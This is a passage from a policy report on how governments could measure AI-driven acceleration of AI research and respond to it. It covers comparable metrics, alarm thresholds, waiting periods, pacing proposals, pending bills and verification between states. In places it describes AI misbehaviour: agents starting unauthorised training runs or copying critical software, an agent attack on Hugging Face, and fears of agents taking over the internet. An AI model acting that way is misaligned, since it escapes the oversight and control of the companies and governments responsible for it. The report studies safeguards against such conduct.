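They would also let CAISI sign contracts with the same companies, for instance to subsidise compute for safety teams. That could make companies more welcoming, but CAISI would then be both their partner and their inspector. Even without such contracts, embedded staff may come to see things as their hosts do, especially if they hope to work there one day. Rotating staff between companies would reduce this problem and teach them how differently companies use the same terms.

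### Making two companies' figures comparable

Even honest and well-checked figures can mislead when a government compares them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may differ in how they define categories of work and how they credit AI. Five conditions would remove most of this problem.

Companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. Anthropic's own figures are 80% when measured by share of code and 26% by share of tasks, so a company reporting the first measure could look three times as automated as one reporting the second, even if their work were the same. Chan and colleagues note that standard tax definitions of research and development already offer a common base for spending figures. For the work itself, Toner and colleagues suggest counting the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. That takes judgement, but many trivial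 fixes would inflate it less than they would inflate a count of tasks.

Governments can track acceleration more reliably if companies measure it against a fixed baseline year. A company that always compares itself with the previous year could accelerate for a decade without reporting that its pace had doubled. For example, if its models gained 10 points on an index in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, its pace in 2026 was twice that of 2024 but only a third higher than that of 2025.

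The government or its auditor should draw a random sample of tasks from all of the company's work, so that the company can't choose impressive or harmless examples. If AI leads 26% of tasks, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an answer within three percentage points of that. The main difficulty is getting a complete list of tasks to sample from. An auditor could compare the list with the payroll and the computing bill, since a large block of staff or chip time with no matching tasks would suggest that the list is incomplete.

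Anthropic's index relies on ratings by Claude, its own model. Raters the company does not control could score the sample and, as far as the records allow, not be told which company or model did the work. Some tasks from each company should go to the same raters, because two teams that never see each other's cases will come to differ on what counts as "leading". Chan and colleagues similarly propose that an outside organisation could run staff surveys in the same way at every company.

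Reliable figures have to cover unreleased models, because the models that matter most for research may never reach customers. Toner and colleagues expect a company to keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive position. They list the gap between internal and public models among the easiest indicators to collect. A report that covers only released models could show steady progress while that gap grows.

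Even if a company meets all five conditions, a yearly report might come after several new models, too late to be useful. Quarterly reports would work better, and the state laws already require them for risk summaries.

Fixed definitions also become outdated. Toner and colleagues worry that a legal requirement could lock in measures that researchers later find useless. A legislature can avoid this by writing the duty to report into the law and leaving the definitions to an agency. After each change, the agency should keep collecting figures under the old definition for a while, or it will lose the baseline for comparing new figures with earlier ones.

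### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies' first objection is to revealing trade secrets. McCandlish's argument for Anthropic's redactions also applies to government files if they leak. A single office holding every company's compute plans would be an attractive target for spies.

Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already. They think the public interest in what each company does to automate its research outweighs commercial sensitivity, except for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. They still don't want a law that forces companies to publish automation metrics. They would keep legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave, and rely on persuasion for the rest.

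Persuasion seems too weak to get accurate figures where companies have the most reason to distort them. Requiring companies to report confidentially would be a reasonable middle course, and a government could begin with the less revealing metrics. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because it shows a company's resources and research productivity. They rate the share of research spending that goes to compute as only moderately sensitive, because it reveals no techniques. That share is easy to misread on its own, so it would only be a starting point.

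The second objection comes from staff, because software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen could also show a manager who is slow. People who fear this will change how they work. Chan and colleagues propose reporting averages and medians across all researchers. A government could go further and forbid companies to use the data to judge individuals, or have an outside body collect it and withhold names. Sampling the logs of AI agents is less intrusive but misses work people do without AI.

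The cost depends on the measure. Companies already track headcount, salaries and compute in detail, so Chan and colleagues consider these figures fairly easy to produce. Trials that compare people with and without AI cost far more. The cost of rating a sample of tasks falls in between. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 tasks would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. New York divides the costs of its regulator's office among the large developers.

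A less obvious drawback of strict legal duties is that officials could learn less from companies. Toner and colleagues warn that such duties may give company lawyers more say over what staff tell the government, and so reduce the informal conversations that some officials value. A short list of mandatory figures would limit that risk better than a long one, and officials could still ask about everything else.

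## Decisions governments could base on the figures

A government with accurate figures still has to decide how to respond, and IST finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Asking a company for more data takes a few weeks of somebody's time, while stopping work on its next model could let competitors overtake it. A pause may therefore need much stronger evidence than a data request.

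### Matching indicators to decisions

The table lists six decisions, roughly from cheap to costly.

| Decision | Indicator that fits | How early it must warn | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more data | Automation share; gap between internal and public models | About three months | Staff time | Later decisions rest on guesses |
| Require notice before internal deployment | A new model's results on research tasks | Days or weeks, before staff start using it | A short delay | The model has already helped build its successor |
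| Raise security requirements | Forecasts from time horizons and uplift | Two years or more | Money and slower work | Thieves get a model they can keep improving |
| Require human approval of key research steps | AI's part in major decisions; share of work without human involvement | Before staff lose track of how models are made | Research waits for reviewers | Nobody can check what AI changed |
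| Slow or pause some development | AI-attributable acceleration; feedback strength | Several months, to allow for detection and legal action | Delayed benefits, a smaller lead | Safeguards fall behind |
| Negotiate limits with other states | Chips and their uses, as far as each side can inspect them | Years | A state limits itself for nothing | No agreement is ready when states need one |

Security needs far more warning than its place in the table suggests. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. A capability index shows that the pace of AI progress has doubled about three months after the change begins, so a government that waited for that signal would get its protection years too late. It has to act on forecasts. The spending isn't wasted if a forecast is wrong, because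 the models are worth stealing anyway. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks China may already be able to steal model weights from US companies, and expects both parties to support a law that makes companies fix this weakness.

A general index may be the wrong test for deciding when companies must notify governments before deploying a model internally. The unreleased Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index did much better than its predecessors on a test of replacing researchers. A notice rule should therefore use tests that resemble research work. Such a rule would also help governments track models that companies use internally. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British institutes had no way to do this and tested models only before public release.

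The faster research gets, the larger the share of time human approval takes. If a research cycle takes ten days, a review that adds one day makes research about 9% slower. If AI cuts the cycle to two days, the same review makes research a third slower. Companies will therefore be most tempted to drop the review when AI is doing the most work, so a government that wants people to keep approving key steps should probably require approval before the cycle gets that short.

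### Acting on an imperfect alarm

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dangerous acceleration in any year, and an alarm sounds in 80% of dangerous years and 15% of harmless ones. In 1,000 such years, it would sound in 80 of the 100 dangerous years and 135 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 215 alarms would be correct, so the chance of danger after an alarm is about 37%.

Whether 37% is enough depends on the measure. Suppose that requiring notice and extra data costs 1 unit and avoids 10 units of harm if the danger is real. A pause costs 40 units and avoids 80. (The values are invented.) A measure is worth taking when

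chance of danger > cost of the measure / harm it would avoid

The cheap measure is therefore justified if the chance of danger is at least 10%, and the pause if it is at least 50%. One alarm easily justifies the cheap measure, which then has an expected benefit of 3.7 units for a cost of 1. It doesn't justify the pause, which has an expected benefit of about 30 units for a cost of 40.

Now add a second indicator that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

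| Evidence | Chance of danger | Cheap measure? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator, silent | 2.5% | No | No |
| One indicator, alarm | 37% | Yes | No |
| Two independent indicators, both alarm | 76% | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent indicators, only one alarms | 12% | Yes, just | No |
| Both alarm, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 49% | Yes | No, just |

The last row is probably the most realistic for the figures now available, since a burst of training on easily checked tasks could raise both METR's time horizon and the capability indices. Pairing an index with a randomised trial of uplift would be better, because the two would have different sources of error.

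A government that requires two alarms before acting will miss 36% of the real cases, compared with 20% if it relies on one. It can reduce this problem by demanding the data for a second indicator as soon as one alarm sounds, which is less disruptive than a pause. It can then decide whether to impose a pause once it has the second indicator's result.

Two people can also accept the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who starts with a 30% chance of danger will be at 70% after a single alarm, while someone who starts at 2% will be at about 10%. The size of the harm matters just as much. If a pause would avoid 1,000 units of harm rather than 80, it is justified at a 4% chance of danger, so a person who believes this would pause before any alarm sounded. People who want to ban superintelligence outright hold roughly this position.

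The 15% false-alarm rate assumed for the hypothetical alarm may also be too low. The method that Ho and colleagues tested for detecting acceleration gave false alarms in 38% of simulations.

### The workshop's two thresholds

Clymer and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 people from research, industry, civil society and policymaking in several countries. The workshop built on a 2024 call by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Nobody had worked out what would count as meaningful approval. The participants agreed on two thresholds, and on precautions companies should have in place before reaching each one.

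A company crosses the automation threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The layoffs would remove about half of its research labour. Giving up AI would have the same effect if AI had doubled its researchers' productivity, so the threshold corresponds roughly to an uplift of two. Anthropic would be past the threshold by Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, but short of it by Redwood's 1.55. The definition is therefore easier to meet than its phrase "automate most internal research and engineering" suggests.

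By then, according to Clymer and colleagues, a company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, even if AI does much of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse its chips, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. These controls have to work even against an AI trying to get around them, unless the company has strong evidence that it can trust the AI.

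The acceleration threshold is much higher. A company crosses it when AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, meaning capabilities sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before reaching this threshold, companies should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks from new capabilities, including those of internal models. They should also be able to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI itself from copying their critical software.

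Companies may never cross the acceleration threshold, because it requires a kind of feedback loop that Clymer and colleagues call speculative. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for this threshold. They write that a developer might notice that improvement has stopped, but could not be confident about whether a gently sloping trend would last. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A legislature that wanted to use them as triggers would have to supply its own measurements.

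### Measures that don't depend on the forecast

Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would perform well whether AI research speeds up sharply or not. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose five tests based on a similar idea in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A measure should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

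Requests for data pass these tests fairly easily, and so do better security and research on verification. A general pause fails at least the test of doing little harm if the danger turns out to be small. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. If slowing it becomes necessary, they would first define the level at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Beyond that level, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Companies could then keep their staff and chips busy, which should make the policy easier to accept, although officials would have to tell risky research from safe research.

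IST wants to develop thresholds together with procedures for monitoring and escalation. It assumes that recursive self-improvement will arrive through many compounding improvements in models and the software around them, not through one breakthrough. If that is right, graded responses make more sense than a single trigger. Jackson's question about which configurations need stronger safeguards also fits a graded approach, because a company can move from a low-risk set-up to a high-risk one without training a new model.

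### Calls to pace development

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published by employees of AI companies in the summer of 2026, asked governments to control the speed of frontier AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI's help with research had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

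He wanted evaluators embedded at every leading company, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

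Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main provisions, including risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and a government power to block unsafe models. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a powerful model before using it to develop a successor.

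OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different limit the same month. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity and other measures until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A company can calculate perplexity with little computation during training, before a model has done anything dangerous. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so the limit would need the other measures too. Pachocki didn't say where the limit should be.

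Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's governor has recommended a third approach, capping the computing power that a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Wiblin supports the plan. The cap would target the feedback loop directly without restricting products. To enforce it, the state would need an agreed way to measure AI-driven research, and companies could relabel some of that research as product development or safety work.

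### What a waiting period would do

A waiting period lengthens the time between making a better model and using it in research. In the earlier example of a loop with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small lead doubles in about 23 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would raise this to 25 months, and a 90-day wait to 34.

The effect would be much larger if AI had already shortened the cycle. With a new generation every month, the lead would double in under four months. A 14-day wait would extend that to five and a half months, and a 90-day wait to 15 months. The rule therefore does little to slow today's pace, but it would slow the runaway progress that people fear most. The calculation assumes the company wouldn't have spent the waiting time on testing anyway. The company could also continue its research with the previous model, so the wait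 doesn't stop the loop.

Even so, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that a takeoff would need six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Anthropic's wait is an experiment, and the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei's aim to "prevent it from accelerating out of control". Häggström's objection seems right for that purpose, since a rule meant for a takeoff should still provide a useful amount of time during one.

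### The case against slowing down

Nobody has shown that the feedback loop can sustain itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress, but *Iron Makes Iron* suggests another possible cause. Leading companies have also greatly increased the compute they use to run AI for engineering, experiment design and data generation. If this drives the acceleration, it depends on how much money companies can raise and may slow when they stop buying chips. This explanation is consistent with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, because AI would still be doing the extra work, but it counts against assuming that the acceleration would continue by itself.

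A slowdown would also delay benefits. The same essay, whose author works at OpenAI, cites new medicines, new materials and fixes for software flaws that hostile states may already know about. AI companies' safety plans depend on better AI to monitor agents and do alignment research, so a ban on using AI to improve AI could also hold back safety. The author still supports embedded evaluators, audits, incident reports and laws that keep people in control of AI development, so the two sides disagree less about requiring human approval than about pacing.

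Anthropic concedes that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. A company that is three months ahead would lose its lead during a 90-day wait if its rivals didn't wait too. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Others worry that the leading domestic companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that leading companies would also need exemptions from competition law to agree on limits. Companies that may legally discuss how fast to develop products could easily use those talks to protect themselves. Weak rules can also serve a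 company. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked draft law that Anthropic had circulated in October because it could have blocked stronger regulation later. Amodei's November outline goes further than that draft. A government can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having someone other than the companies set the limits.

Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. To enforce such a ban, regulators would have to recognise that level of capability before a company reached it, which is harder than measuring the current pace of progress.

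### Government action since October

President Trump has resisted slowing AI down, and in September he vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But his administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They also say that the MONITOR Act, a Senate proposal to license advanced models before release, would in effect make the administration's current practice official.

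The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is the first federal bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of research and set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

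A limit on how fast capabilities grow would be hard to enforce with current indices. Claude Fable 5's score on Epoch's index has a 90% range more than six points wide, so a company that exceeded a limit of 15 points a year by two or three points could plausibly deny it. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to check, because companies keep exact records of those inputs.

The bill would let the government order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than 20-fold in that time.

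Congress may not pass it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won large majorities in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks that is unlikely for a strong bill at the current level of concern, but possible for whistleblower protection, incident reports and emergency shutdown switches. These are mostly the cheaper measures, which governments can also justify with the least certain evidence.

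California could act sooner. The governor's plan would cap research compute and let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The plan had not become law by early December, but the incoming governor has promised to pursue it.

### Verifying limits between states

Two governments that agreed to slow AI research would each need to know whether the other was complying. Anthropic says a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have agreed before on ways to inspect each other's weapons, but this took decades.

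No state is likely to let a rival read its researchers' messages or test its best internal models, so most of the indicators used inside companies won't work for checking an agreement between rival states. Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips each side has, where they are, and how much computing each large data centre does. They would then have to find out what the chips are doing, because the same ones can train a model, serve customers or run thousands of automated researchers. To enforce a limit on automated research, inspectors would have to distinguish that last use from the others, and they couldn't do so from electricity use.

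Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on compute. Suppose a country secretly keeps 10% of its chips outside an agreement, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After two years, the hidden chips can do what would have taken 90% of the country's chips at the start. Negotiators would have to either agree on how fast methods are improving and lower the limit regularly, or make sure that inspectors could find even small hidden reserves.

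Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, so that countries that don't trust each other could reach an agreement later. The work would be useful even if nobody ever decided to pause AI development. It has to start before there is an alarm, because inspectors need working methods on the day an agreement starts.

In September 2026 the United States and China took a much easier first step by agreeing to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed their new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either side to measure the other's research. The hotline could still help with false alarms, because a government that sees a sudden jump in the other's capabilities could ask about it before responding.
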